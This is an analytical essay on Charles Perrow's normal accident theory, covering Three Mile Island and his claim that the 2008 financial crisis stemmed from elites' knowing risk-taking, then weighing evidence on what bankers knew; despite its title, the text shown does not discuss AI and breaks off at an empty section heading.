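# Perrow's "The Meltdown Was Not an Accident": Deliberate Risk-Taking, System Accidents and the Blame for AI Harms

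## What Perrow meant by a normal accident

Charles Perrow (1925–2019) was an American sociologist who studied large organisations and the people who hold power in them. He is best known for normal accident theory, the claim that some technologies are so complex and so tightly connected that serious accidents in them are inevitable, however hard everyone tries to be safe. In his 2010 chapter "The Meltdown Was Not an Accident", he argued that powerful people had knowingly taken the risks that caused the 2008 financial crisis, so it was not an accident of this kind.

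Perrow recalled in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) that each edition of his textbook *Complex Organizations* argued more strongly that power explains how organisations behave. According to IEEE Spectrum's profile *A Career That's No Accident*, he had never thought about industrial accidents until 1979, when a presidential commission asked him for a paper on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He read the reports and quickly decided that something other than power was at work. His book *Normal Accidents* followed in 1984. In this sense, his explanation of the 2008 financial meltdown returns to his older subject, power.

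### Complexity and coupling

A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow. One of Perrow's examples in *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999) is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a submerged wreck on the Mississippi. By chance, the gash was where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft into the engine room and evaporated into an explosive gas, which a spark ignited. The closeness of the cargo to the engines had created a link that nobody designed. Other hidden links come from parts that serve two units at once, from feedback loops, and from instruments with which operators must infer what they cannot see.

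Perrow contrasts complex interactions with linear ones, in which a failure follows the expected sequence and people can see where it is going. The difference is a matter of degree. Linear interactions predominate in every system, and according to Piccard's (2011) summary in *Book Review Normal Accidents*, the systems at risk are those where perhaps 90 per cent of interactions are linear rather than 99 per cent.

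In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly causes the next because there is little time or slack. Processes cannot be paused, steps must happen in a fixed order, and the only buffers and substitutes are those that designers put in beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can stop, improvise or find a replacement.

A system can have either property without the other, which gives four combinations. The examples below come from *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry Perrow wrote around 2001.

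| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

Surprises both arise and spread before anyone has worked out what they are only in the nuclear plant's corner of the table. Nobody can stop a dam failure, but everyone understands what is happening. A university is full of unexpected interactions, and people there even value them, but a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a bad decision. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle does not combine with a fault near the end in ways that are hard to understand.

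Perrow used this to separate two types of accident. In a component failure accident, parts fail and the consequences follow in a sequence people had anticipated. In a system accident, his other name for a normal accident, several failures interact in a way nobody had anticipated. Both types start with a broken part or a mistake, but component failure accidents are far more common. Perrow also held that people could prevent component failure accidents, so the classification bears on blame.

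### Three Mile Island

A reactor of the Three Mile Island type heats water in a sealed primary loop. That water passes its heat to a second loop, whose steam drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, part water and part steam, controls the pressure in the primary loop. The core must stay under water even after the chain reaction stops, because decaying radioactive material keeps producing heat.

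The President's Commission, in *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, timed the events of 28 March 1979 to the second. Just after four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the second loop stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air lines that controlled a purifier's valves. The same leak had occurred at least twice before. The turbine shut down. With less heat leaving the primary loop, pressure there rose and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened. Both responses were as designed. Eight seconds in, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction, leaving about 6 per cent of the heat to remove.

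Emergency pumps started to replace the lost feedwater, but they pumped against closed valves. Workers had shut these for a test two days earlier and may never have reopened them. Two lights on the control panel showed the problem; a maintenance tag covered one, and the operator missed the other. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. The panel light for that valve showed only that the electrical signal had changed, not the valve's position, so the operators assumed it had shut. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of the total, escaped through the valve and through a drain line that the operators had opened.

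Perrow counted four failures here: the stopped pumps, the closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading indicator. The staff could have handled any one of them easily, he thought. (The commission concluded that the closed valves, which an operator opened after eight minutes, had no significant effect on the outcome beyond adding to the confusion.)

Together, the failures misled the operators in the control room about how much water the core had. Two minutes in, with pressure falling, two injection pumps came on automatically and began pouring about 1,000 gallons a minute into the primary loop, which is what the core needed. But the plant had no gauge for the water level around the core, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer. That level was rising, at first because the coolant was heating up and expanding, and later because water in the core was flashing into steam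 and pushing the rest up into the pressurizer. The operators had been trained to dread a completely full pressurizer, called "going solid", which makes pressure hard to control and can damage the equipment. So they took steps that would have been sensible if the plant had too much water. They shut off one pump, throttled the other to under 100 gallons a minute, and a few minutes later began draining water out.

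The operators had other clues. The pipe below the relief valve was hot, but a slight leak usually kept it hot. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the computer that printed them fell an hour and a half behind. When the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam, the operators turned them off to protect them. Someone finally closed a backup valve at 6:22. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core was above the water, and over half of the core melted, according to Perrow's later account. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, reports no detectable effects on anyone's health.

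Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, blamed the operators. The President's Commission also found that the core would have escaped damage despite the stuck valve if they had left the injection pumps alone. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, replied that throttling the pumps became an error only in retrospect. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had done the same thing in a similar incident in 1977. Some of Babcock & Wilcox's own experts shared the fear of going solid, and a memo warning against throttling had stalled in the company for months. The instructions the company sent out after the accident proved dangerous at another plant. Operators also have to decide whether to cut the flow before they can know what kind of leak they are dealing with. Perrow wrote in the book, "The system caused the accident, not the operators," a line that the blog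 essay *High reliability organizations* cites as typical of him.

This argument is persuasive about the men in the control room but less so about the companies and the regulator. More than a year before the accident, an engineer at another utility had analysed this combination of a rising pressurizer level and falling pressure. Both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had his analysis, but neither alerted the plants. Perrow answered that such warnings stand out only afterwards, because the industry produced thousands of reports a year and nobody could tell which one would matter. In his encyclopedia entry he conceded that people at all levels of the operating company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he was alarmed that an accident might have come eventually even if they had. That is a claim about the design, and one badly run plant cannot establish it. Perrow later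 narrowed the term "normal accident", and the sociologist Andrew Hopkins has questioned whether even Three Mile Island fits it.

### What "normal" means, and what follows

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because a design with enough complexity and tight enough coupling will sooner or later produce an unmanageable combination of failures, not because they happen often. He made the comparison with death: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." Piccard reports Perrow's estimate that American nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year, that a tenth of these described accidents, and that only 5 or 10 per cent of those were system accidents. That comes to between 15 and 30 system accidents a year, hardly any of which hurt anybody.

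Perrow usually concluded that famous disasters were not normal accidents. The encyclopedia entry covers the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the gas leak at Bhopal, the Chernobyl explosion and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. He judged that none of them was truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes.

If the fault lies in the design, more training and more alarms will not remove it. Perrow argued that safeguards can even create new kinds of accident, because they make a system more complex. Better management also faces a dilemma. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because there is no time to confer and only the people at the top can see the whole system. If it is also complex, people on the spot need to use their own judgement, because only those closest to a small failure can make sense of it. Perrow doubted that any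 organisation could provide both. A rival school, the high reliability theorists, holds that good design and management can compensate for human frailty through redundancy, constant training and a culture of safety.

Perrow's remedies were structural. Engineers can loosen the coupling, or divide a system into modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the next and each can be tested separately. Where neither is possible and the potential for catastrophe is large, he thought society should abandon the system. In 1984 he put nuclear power and nuclear weapons in that group, but he was willing to tolerate and improve chemical plants, mining and air traffic control. He later softened his view, telling IEEE Spectrum that nuclear plants could be made safer than he had once thought.

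### Four states of mind

Redesign can fix a system, but whether a person deserves blame depends mainly on what they wanted and what they knew. This applies, for example, to a landlord whose tenant falls ill from carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas that a faulty boiler can give off.

If a landlord blocks the flue to make his tenant ill because he wants her out, he intends the harm. He is reckless if an engineer has told him the flue is cracked and could poison someone, and he puts off the repair until spring to save money. He does not want anybody hurt, but he has consciously taken a serious risk without a good reason. If he never arranges an inspection, and so does not know the flue is cracked, he is negligent. He has failed to take the care a reasonable landlord would take, and his ignorance does not excuse him. Suppose, finally, that he pays for a service every year and fits an alarm, but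 the flue cracks a week after the service, the alarm has a hidden defect, and that same day a neighbour's builders cover the vent that would have let the gas out. This is a blameless surprise and, on a domestic scale, a normal accident.

The boiler, the gas and the sick tenant are much the same in every version, so working out which version happened may require evidence beyond the boiler, such as a letter from the engineer.

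Perrow's 1981 article described something close to recklessness, which he called the "calculated risk" accident. His example was the launch-pad fire that killed three astronauts. By some reports, the people in charge had considered such a fire possible and run the risk anyway. He expected owners and managers to avoid admitting that they had calculated a risk, since that would make liability easy to assign, and to call the accident a freak event or a one-off fault instead. He also found the category messy, because in one sense somebody calculates every known risk, yet a complex system also has risks that nobody can calculate. The category is also broader than recklessness, since it covers a landlord who knowingly runs the risk of keeping an old but sound boiler, and few people would call him reckless.

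### The 2008 crisis in outline

Perrow's encyclopedia entry lists banking and financial systems among those his theory covers, so the 2008 financial crisis was an obvious candidate for it. There is no agreed account of what caused the crisis, though the order of events is easier to establish. Econlib, an online economics library, points out that the official US inquiry produced three separate narratives.

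House prices in the United States rose for years until 2006, and lenders relaxed their standards. They had once required a deposit of at least 10 per cent, but now accepted 3 per cent or nothing from some buyers. Subprime mortgages, home loans to people with poor credit records, grew quickly. These loans looked safe while prices rose, because a borrower who could not pay could sell the house or borrow more against it.

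Most subprime lenders passed these loans on for securitisation, in which a firm pools mortgages and sells investors claims on the payments. Wall Street firms cut the pools into slices, concentrating the risk of default in some so that the others would seem very safe. Rating agencies, which grade the safety of bonds, gave many slices the top grade, AAA. The securities' issuers paid for the ratings, and the agencies gave too little weight in their models to a broad fall in house prices. Banks also had reason to welcome high grades, because from 2001 regulators let them hold less capital against highly rated slices. AIG, a large insurer, put the chance of default at essentially zero and sold promises to cover defaults on $80 billion of securities.

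The last ingredient was short-term borrowing. Some dealers financed their mortgage securities with loans that ran for a day or a week and put up the securities as collateral, so they had to keep finding lenders. When house prices stopped rising and households began to default, the lenders started to doubt the collateral. They made little profit on these loans, and it was simpler to stop lending than to sort good securities from bad.

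New Century, the largest subprime lender, went bankrupt early in 2007. In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns survived only through a takeover with government help. On 7 September the US Treasury took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies at the centre of the mortgage market, and on 15 September another investment bank, Lehman Brothers, declared bankruptcy. A money market fund that held Lehman's debt had to value its shares below the standard one dollar, and lending between financial institutions froze. AIG could not meet its partners' demands for collateral and asked the government for a bailout. Congress voted down a $700 billion rescue, then passed it on a second vote after the stock market fell.

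## Perrow's argument that the 2008 crisis does not fit his theory

In July 2010, the organisation scholars Michael Lounsbury and Paul Hirsch published *Markets on Trial*, a collection of essays on the crisis. Morgan, Froud and colleagues (2011), in *Capitalism in crisis*, judged it by far the most developed response from their field, but thought its contributors paid too little attention to how a fairly limited problem with subprime loans had spread through the whole financial system. Normal accident theory is about that kind of spread, and three of the chapters used it, but Perrow argued in another chapter that it did not apply to the crisis.

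### The case for a normal accident

Palmer and Maher (2010), in *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, treat the unusually high number of mortgage defaults as the component failure, comparable to the stuck valve at Three Mile Island. Low interest rates and a government policy of encouraging home loans to less creditworthy households helped create the conditions for the meltdown. The defaults then set off interactions in a complex and tightly coupled financial sector that neither its leaders nor government officials were equipped to control. Palmer and Maher do not present the bankers as innocent, since they also give wrongdoing a role in the design of the system and in how the meltdown unfolded.

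Guillén and Suárez (2010), in *The Global Crisis of 2007–2009*, explain how American finance acquired both properties. The division of labour inside large firms created part of the complexity. Quantitative analysts built the products and the pricing models, and managers decided how many billions to invest in each product. The units responsible were often in London, with little supervision from head office, and nobody had a coherent view of the whole. The products also added complexity. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, is a security that pays out from a pool of mortgages, bonds or other debts, and banks made some CDOs out of other CDOs. A credit default swap, which AIG sold, is a promise to pay if a debt goes bad. By December 2007 there were $3 to 4 trillion of CDOs outstanding and $35 to 45 trillion of swaps, and Lehman's bankruptcy the next year affected more than 700,000 counterparties.

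The tight coupling came mainly from borrowing. A firm's own capital gives it slack by absorbing losses first. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervised securities firms, voted to let them borrow more against that capital, and Lehman, Bear Stearns and Morgan Stanley went on to hold assets worth over 30 times their equity. At that ratio, a fall of about 3 per cent in asset values is enough to wipe a firm out. Firms also traded most of the new securities and swaps privately, with no central market, so they struggled to sell or even price them once conditions worsened. Guillén and Suárez think the system might have survived the housing bust with less borrowing and a central market, even if it had stayed just as complex.

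Political decisions contributed to the crisis. In the early 1990s Congress and the regulators considered several plans to oversee derivatives (contracts, such as swaps, whose value depends on some other asset) but shelved them after intense industry lobbying. In 1999 Congress let banks, securities firms and insurers enter one another's businesses, and in 2000 it exempted swaps from oversight by the two federal agencies that might have supervised them. A diversified firm could choose a regulator for each of its businesses. AIG got permission to buy a small savings bank in Delaware and came under the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency with almost no expertise in credit derivatives. From 2004 to 2007 no other agency supervised AIG's London unit, whose derivatives portfolio eventually reached $1.5 trillion.

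### Perrow's reply

Perrow agreed with much of this description. His argument has four steps:

1. The financial system was complex and tightly coupled.
2. In a normal accident, people are trying hard to be safe, and failures interact in ways they did not expect.
3. Before the crisis, key people knew that they were exposing their firms, their clients and society to great risks.
4. So their behaviour caused the crisis, and the system did not.

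Perrow makes the first, third and fourth points directly in *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010). The second comes from his 2012 essay, where he defined a normal accident as one in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe" but complexity and coupling bring the system down anyway. Guillén and Suárez use a looser definition, in which a normal accident is a system failure caused by the combination of complexity and tight coupling, however careful or careless people were. They describe plenty of self-interest, including bonuses that rewarded revenue instead of profit and chief executives who seem to have expected a government rescue. All of this is compatible with a normal accident under their definition, so part of their disagreement with Perrow is about what the term means.

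Perrow's last step was to deny that complexity and coupling caused the crisis, though he allowed that they made deception easier and the consequences more extensive. This does not follow from the other three steps. Suppose a man burns rubbish during a drought, knowing that sparks might reach the timber houses next door, and the whole street burns down. He is reckless, and without him there would have been no fire. But if the houses had stood further apart, he might have destroyed only one of them. Similarly, much of what needs explaining about 2008 is why the damage went so far beyond the bad loans, and the financial system's tight coupling matters a great deal to that explanation.

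Perrow was more guarded in an April 2010 talk at CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University. According to CISAC's summary, *Markets, Information, and the Spreading of Risks* (2010), he complained that other scholars had neglected human agents, and he called explanations based on structure and culture "valuable but incomplete". This position is much easier to defend than the claim that the system was not the cause.

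The argument depends mostly on step 3, which covers several different things a person might know. Perrow wrote in the 2012 essay that Goldman Sachs bet against the loans it was selling to clients just before the collapse. Bankers who do that presumably know that their clients may lose, but they need not expect their own firm to fail, and the bet is a way of protecting it. Someone who expects widespread mortgage defaults also need not foresee that banks will stop lending to one another.

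### Ideology and "knowing malfeasance"

Perrow also argued against the neoinstitutional explanation, which traces behaviour to shared ideologies, norms and imitation. A neoinstitutional chapter in the same volume, *Terminal isomorphism and the self-destructive potential of success* (2010), attributes the spread of subprime lending and securitisation to weak outside regulation, new norms and strong pressure to copy rivals. (Isomorphism here means that organisations grow alike.) The chapter adds that the leading firms moved in fairly closed networks and learned "superstitiously", roughly meaning that they credited their practices with successes that had other causes. It treats the breakdown as unanticipated.

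Perrow objected that this turns the elites into victims. He accepted that ideologies have real effects on many people inside and outside firms, and a junior mortgage broker may well have believed that house prices would keep rising. But he argued that financial elites had crafted the ideologies and changed the institutions for personal ends, fully aware that the public and even their own firms could suffer. He suggested calling this "knowing malfeasance". In a passage quoted in Econlib's review of the volume, he wrote that powerful elites "can shape structures in their own narrow interests" and promote free-market ideologies to mask what they are doing.

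Econlib's reviewer doubted that free-market ideology had much to do with it. Officials mostly presented the reforms as modernisation. Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers, whom Guillén and Suárez quote, said in 1999 that the new law replaced "an archaic set of restrictions". A committee of actual free-market economists had wanted to rein in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and it correctly predicted that tying banks' capital requirements to credit ratings would corrupt the ratings. This objection weakens Perrow's argument less than it weakens the view that regulators sincerely believed the ideology. If the ideology was a cover for the banks' interests, the reforms should have followed those interests wherever they conflicted with free-market doctrine. But Perrow does need evidence that the people who promoted the ideology did not believe it themselves, because people can come to believe a comforting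 theory they wrote.

The idea behind "knowing malfeasance" was older than the crisis. Perrow had already written about executive failure, meaning harm that comes from the choices of an organisation's leaders and not from its staff or its structure. *The Enduring Sources of Failure*, the last chapter of his 2007 book *The Next Catastrophe*, lists it separately from organisational and regulatory failure. The distinction matters for blame because an organisational failure, such as a memo getting lost in a large company, can happen without anyone having decided on it.

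The chapter draws its evidence about 2008 from a decade of deregulation, examples of elected representatives, regulatory officials and firms, and the many warnings. Perrow himself calls this evidence anecdotal. In the 2012 essay he wrote that the warnings came from government agencies, the firms' own risk assessors, well-known investors such as Warren Buffett, extensive press coverage, and a handful of hedge funds that had bet against firms with large subprime holdings. Such examples can show that some people saw the danger, but they are weaker evidence of what the decision-makers believed. Perrow's claim that firms "ignored" the warnings could describe an executive who read them and thought they were wrong, or one who thought they were right and carried on because the money was good. Only the second executive's conduct fits "knowing malfeasance", though the first may be negligent.

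### Warnings and the status of Three Mile Island

Perrow also blamed other disasters on management failures that complexity and coupling had aided but not caused. He had already excluded Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* from his theory, and in the 2012 essay he did the same for BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and the meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan.

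Fukushima seems to have changed category in Perrow's work. The abstract of his November 2011 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* cites it as the kind of unpredictable, cascading disaster that results from normal accidents (Perrow, 2011). A year later, by his account, the plant's operator, TEPCO, admitted that it had known of warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis and had chosen to ignore them. This new evidence about the managers is enough to reclassify the disaster on the strict definition, even though the reactors were the same.

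But if ignored warnings disqualify a case, it is hard to see how Three Mile Island still counts as a normal accident. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, argued that it was never one in Perrow's sense, and that management failures, especially failures to communicate information, readily explain it. He added that Perrow's theory came from a wish to take the blame off front-line operators, which the management explanation does equally well. Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, included Three Mile Island and Bhopal side by side in a table of accidents and their warnings. The table lists a journalist's warning and an earlier leak for Bhopal, and for Three Mile Island an earlier "exact replica" of the events, at plants in Ohio and Switzerland.

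The official findings support the same conclusion. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island quotes a Babcock & Wilcox engineer who wrote, more than a year before the accident, that the Ohio incident could well have uncovered the core if the plant had been running at full power. In January 1978, an NRC official had also pointed out the likely operator error. Using a 1974 reactor safety study, the commission concluded that the industry should have expected an accident like this one after more than 400 reactor-years of operation in the United States. Perrow wrote in 1981 that the plant had taken three emergency feedwater pumps out of service two weeks before the accident and left them out, in violation of federal regulations.

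Perrow argued that such warnings stand out only in hindsight, and he criticised investigators for digging through the wreckage until they find "what can pass for an unheeded warning". A lawyer could have used the same argument to defend the bankers.

Still, the two cases differ. The nuclear warnings arrived among reports of many other faults, while before 2008 many people were pointing to the same danger and some had bet money on it. The people who received the warnings also seem to have behaved differently. The manager at Babcock & Wilcox who did not act on the engineers' memo explained that his office had given it a low priority because new safety standards were taking up its time, and some of his colleagues shared the operators' fear of going solid. Nobody in Perrow's account of the nuclear case concluded that the core would melt and kept quiet for the money, but he claimed that the elites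 did something close to that in 2008.

A better test, then, is whether someone with the power to act understood the danger and accepted it. By that test, Three Mile Island was not knowing malfeasance. It was not a normal accident on the strict definition either, because the company broke the rules on its emergency pumps and so was not trying very hard to play safe. Many disasters probably fall between these two categories. Their failures interact unexpectedly, but the strict definition excludes them because the organisation was careless. Part of the 2008 crisis may be like this too.

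The narrow definition has another drawback. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins complains that the theory covers very few accidents, and that attempts to expand it with ideas about power and interest groups end up replacing it. Perrow avoids the second criticism in 2010 because he openly sets the theory aside and offers a different explanation. The first is harder to avoid, because if almost no famous disaster is a normal accident, learning that the financial crisis was not one is not very informative. The substance of the chapter is its claim about what powerful people knew.

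### Choosing to build a fragile system

Perrow's book suggests a way for both accounts to be true. In its closing words, which the internet research group CAIDA reproduces, he locates the problem in systems rather than in individual motives or errors, but adds that "they are systems that elites have constructed". The lobbying that Guillén and Suárez describe fits this well. A banker who presses Congress to leave swaps unregulated knows that he is removing a protection, but he need not foresee the chain of failures that follows years later. Bankers can therefore be reckless in building the system, and the way it collapses can still surprise everyone.

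Palmer calls a related combination "normal accidental wrongdoing". Misangyi (2014), in a review of Palmer's book *Normal Organizational Wrongdoing*, explains that an accident can count as wrongdoing because Palmer defines wrongdoing as any behaviour that the authorities responsible for controlling it label as wrongful. People in a complex, tightly coupled system may cause a disaster without being inclined to do anything wrong, but the accident is still wrongdoing under this definition if the authorities then condemn what they did.

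This reconciles the vocabulary better than the two positions. Perrow made a claim about what people knew, and its truth does not depend on what a regulator later decides. Palmer acknowledges that if no authority has labelled conduct as wrong, his definition can leave it out even when most people would consider it wrong. That gap is awkward here because, as Palmer and Maher mention, it is difficult to label those responsible for the meltdown as wrongdoers, and if Perrow is right, some of them had helped to rewrite the rules.

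### What each account would have governments do

In his 1981 article, Perrow wrote that a serious liability system would reduce calculated-risk accidents, because owners would bear the cost of the risks they ran, but could not eliminate normal accidents. By that reasoning, punishment and liability would be worthwhile in the case of 2008 if the elites knew the risks they were taking.

Palmer and Maher expect less from the law. According to UC Davis' *Organizational Crime*, they think ethics training and legal reforms have limited value because much wrongdoing comes from "mindless, mundane processes" such as rules and hierarchy. Palmer (2013) advises managers to become more aware of the grey area they work in and the forces that influence them there. That may help people who drift into wrongdoing, but it would do nothing about an executive who is already fully aware.

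Guillén and Suárez set out three options for the financial system. Governments could let large, diversified firms keep innovating but make them borrow less and trade derivatives on a transparent market. They could keep firms small and specialised and let them borrow more. Or they could reduce both complexity and coupling. Guillén and Suárez prefer the first, partly because they expect financial interests to fight the third and perhaps get it reversed.

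Schneiberg and Bartley, also in *Markets on Trial*, describe a "high modernist" approach, in which regulators and rating agencies get better at estimating complex risks and handling uncertainty in existing markets. The alternative is to redesign the markets, with simpler products, fewer connections between them, and separate sectors of community banks, credit unions, mutuals and public institutions, so that one failure does not cause others.

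Perrow's remedy is close to this second route. He regarded the separation of commercial from investment banking after the Great Depression as a form of modularity, and thought its repeal in 1999 had magnified the risks. His model of a healthy industry was the textile trade around nineteenth-century Philadelphia, where small family firms opened and closed and workers moved from one to the next, unlike the giant integrated mills of New England. He also had a political reason for breaking up large firms. According to *Risky business*, a review of *The Next Catastrophe* in Issues in Science and Technology, he wanted regulation "to prevent the aggregation of power in private hands".

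Lower borrowing would help under either explanation, because it reduces the damage from both reckless bets and surprises. But the choice of explanation matters for the option that Guillén and Suárez prefer, which leaves the largest firms intact and able to lobby. If Perrow was right about what their leaders knew, those firms would probably have the new borrowing limits removed once that became profitable.

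## Evidence on whether bankers knew the risks

Perrow had only examples to support his premise that key people knew the risks to their firms, their clients and society. Most of the systematic research came out after his chapter. It covers warnings inside firms, the descriptions of mortgages in securities, executives' share sales, and the houses that bankers bought for themselves. Most of this evidence about bankers' beliefs is indirect. It also concerns different people, and a trader may know things that his chief executive does not.

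### Warnings inside the firms

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, concluded in January 2011 that the financial crisis had been avoidable. It said that financial leaders and regulators had ignored warnings and failed to question, understand or manage the growing risks. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) quote the Commission's statement that "Alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions".

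This helps Perrow less than it might seem to, because a crisis can be avoidable even if nobody foresaw it, as long as somebody should have, and an executive who failed to understand a risk did not knowingly take it.

Freddie Mac is a clearer case because its chief executive, Richard Syron, received a specific warning. The economist Arnold Kling recounts in *The financial crisis* that the company's chief risk officer, David Andrukonis, wrote to Syron early in 2004 to argue against buying mortgages that lenders had made with reduced documentation. Andrukonis left shortly afterwards, and Freddie Mac bought more high-risk mortgages. Kling also cites reports that Syron wanted to keep the company active in a changing market and believed it had a mission to serve minority and low-income home buyers. Those motives may bear on whether the risk was justified, but Syron had still been warned about it.

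Stanton, a former member of the Commission's staff, compared four large financial firms that withstood the crisis with eight that did not in an article for The American Interest. He reports that Freddie Mac's chief executive fired his chief risk officer in 2005 and that Lehman's sidelined his in 2007. At the more successful firms, people who wanted to do deals had to argue their case with those responsible for limiting risk. Officials at the failed firms complained that they could not have foreseen a fall of 30 to 40 per cent in house prices. Stanton replies that the surviving firms did not foresee it either, but had kept strong balance sheets, avoided risky products, or cut back at the first signs of trouble.

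Twelve firms is a small sample, and some of the survivors may just have been lucky. But if the comparison is fair, it is good evidence of negligence, because it shows which precautions similar firms took without special foresight. It is much weaker evidence that executives at the failed firms knew what they were risking.

The executives denied knowing the risks. Spencer (2012) reports in *Engineering Financial Safety* that all the Bear Stearns executives who testified to the Commission likened the firm's collapse to "an act of God". AIG's former chief executive, Martin Sullivan, testified that he had received regular reports on the London unit but had not realised the size of its exposure, which had reached $78 billion by 2007. This testimony deserves little weight because ignorance was the most convenient defence for these witnesses. If Sullivan really did not know, he was not reckless,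 but he may still have been negligent.

### False descriptions of mortgages

A borrower's equity is the home's value minus what the borrower owes on it. It matters to investors because borrowers who owe more than the house is worth have much less reason to keep paying. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, found that sellers' contractual disclosures misstated this equity for 7 to 14 per cent of loans. The default rate on those loans was 70 per cent higher than that of similar loans. The misstatements probably entered late in the chain between borrower and investor, and they appeared in securities from all the reputable intermediaries.

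If the information became false late in the chain, it is hard to put all the blame on borrowers who lied to their lenders, and someone closer to the sale probably had access to the truth. However, the data concern loans, so they cannot show which employees knew, how senior they were, or how much of the false information came from carelessness. Someone could also overstate a borrower's equity without expecting a crash, thinking the lie harmless because rising prices would soon make it true.

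The Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013), a response to an earlier version of the paper, argued that any deception had little or no effect on investors' decisions and so probably did not play a significant role in the crisis. In the published version, Piskorski and his co-authors report that investors in the affected securities, including large institutions, suffered severe losses. Both could be right, because investors can lose money on a misdescribed loan even if they would have bought it with an accurate description. The Atlanta Fed's objection does not challenge the evidence of dishonesty, but it is a problem for Perrow's argument, which depends on the knowing behaviour having caused the crisis.

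### What executives took out and what they lost

When Bear Stearns collapsed, its former chief executive, James Cayne, received about $61 million for shares that had been worth $963 million at their peak in January 2007. Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, lost $931 million on paper. Many commentators concluded that executives like these could not have understood the risks they were taking.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, thought this account omitted most of the relevant facts. They used company filings to estimate how much the top five executives at each firm received from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008.

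| Millions of January 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns, top five | Lehman, top five |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from selling shares | 1,106 | 850 |
| Value left after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Estimated value of holdings at the start | 798 | 601 |
| Net gain | 664 | 413 |

Neither firm took back any bonuses when the profits they were based on disappeared. Both teams therefore made large net gains over the period, while shareholders who held on throughout lost most of their money.

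Bebchuk and his co-authors accept that the executives did not foresee the collapse, because the executives kept many shares they were free to sell. They argue that executives who can cash out every year on short-term results have an incentive to accept too high a risk of a huge loss at some unknown later date. They do not claim to have shown that this incentive changed anyone's decisions. Their work is therefore evidence that the executives had a motive for recklessness, but it provides little evidence about whether they knew the risks.

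Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, looked at a much larger group, the chief executives of 95 banks and other lenders for which they had complete pay data. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times his total pay for the year. Over the next two years, the average loss on shares was $31.5 million and the median loss was $5.1 million. More than three-quarters of the chief executives reported no share sales, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no hedging against a fall in share prices. Banks also tended to do worse when their chief executives had more money at stake, with stock returns 9.6 percentage points lower for an increase of one standard deviation in that stake. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that these chief executives took risks they believed were good for shareholders but that turned out badly.

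One reply is that Fahlenbrach and Stulz measure losses from the end of 2006, near the peak, and so do not count what executives had cashed out earlier. Another is that a risk can benefit shareholders while harming everyone else, so a chief executive could be loyal to his shareholders and still be reckless towards the public. Fahlenbrach and Stulz themselves discuss research on this conflict, in which a bank's shareholders gain from extra risk at the expense of its lenders and the government agency that insures its deposits.

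An executive can also keep his shares and still be reckless. Suppose he thinks his firm has a 1 in 20 chance of failing in any given year. Each year the firm will probably survive, so he holds on to most of his shares and collects his bonus. But over eight years the chance of failure is about one in three, which is a serious risk to run with other people's money. The share data are therefore good evidence that most chief executives did not expect a collapse soon, but not that they thought the risk was small.

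### Why the firms kept so much of the risk

Kling made a related argument about firms in an essay for the Hoover Institution. If banks and insurers had only been deliberately foisting risks on others, he wrote, they would have survived. He took the size of the losses at Bear Stearns, Lehman and elsewhere as a sign that the firms were deceiving themselves.

Kling's explanation is a divide between "suits" and "geeks". The geeks, the staff who modelled mortgage defaults, thought the top ratings on mortgage securities were faulty. According to economists he cites, large Wall Street firms had internal models in which an AAA mortgage security was far riskier than an AAA corporate bond. The suits, the executives who made the decisions, trusted the ratings.

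This is a strong objection to the idea that whole firms planned to dump bad loans on their clients. But Stanton notes that one part of Citigroup could be reducing its exposure to a troubled market while another part was increasing it, so the people selling a product could have known it was bad while colleagues elsewhere kept buying it. The lighter capital requirements for highly rated securities, which Kling himself stresses, also gave banks a reason to keep them. Executives can also take their money out before their firm goes bankrupt.

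In Kling's account, too, people inside the firms knew a good deal about the risks. Whether his account excuses the executives depends on why that knowledge did not reach or persuade them. He says the financial engineers failed to educate key executives, but one of his own examples of the divide between the two groups is Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, where executives went ahead despite internal warnings.

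### Bankers' own houses

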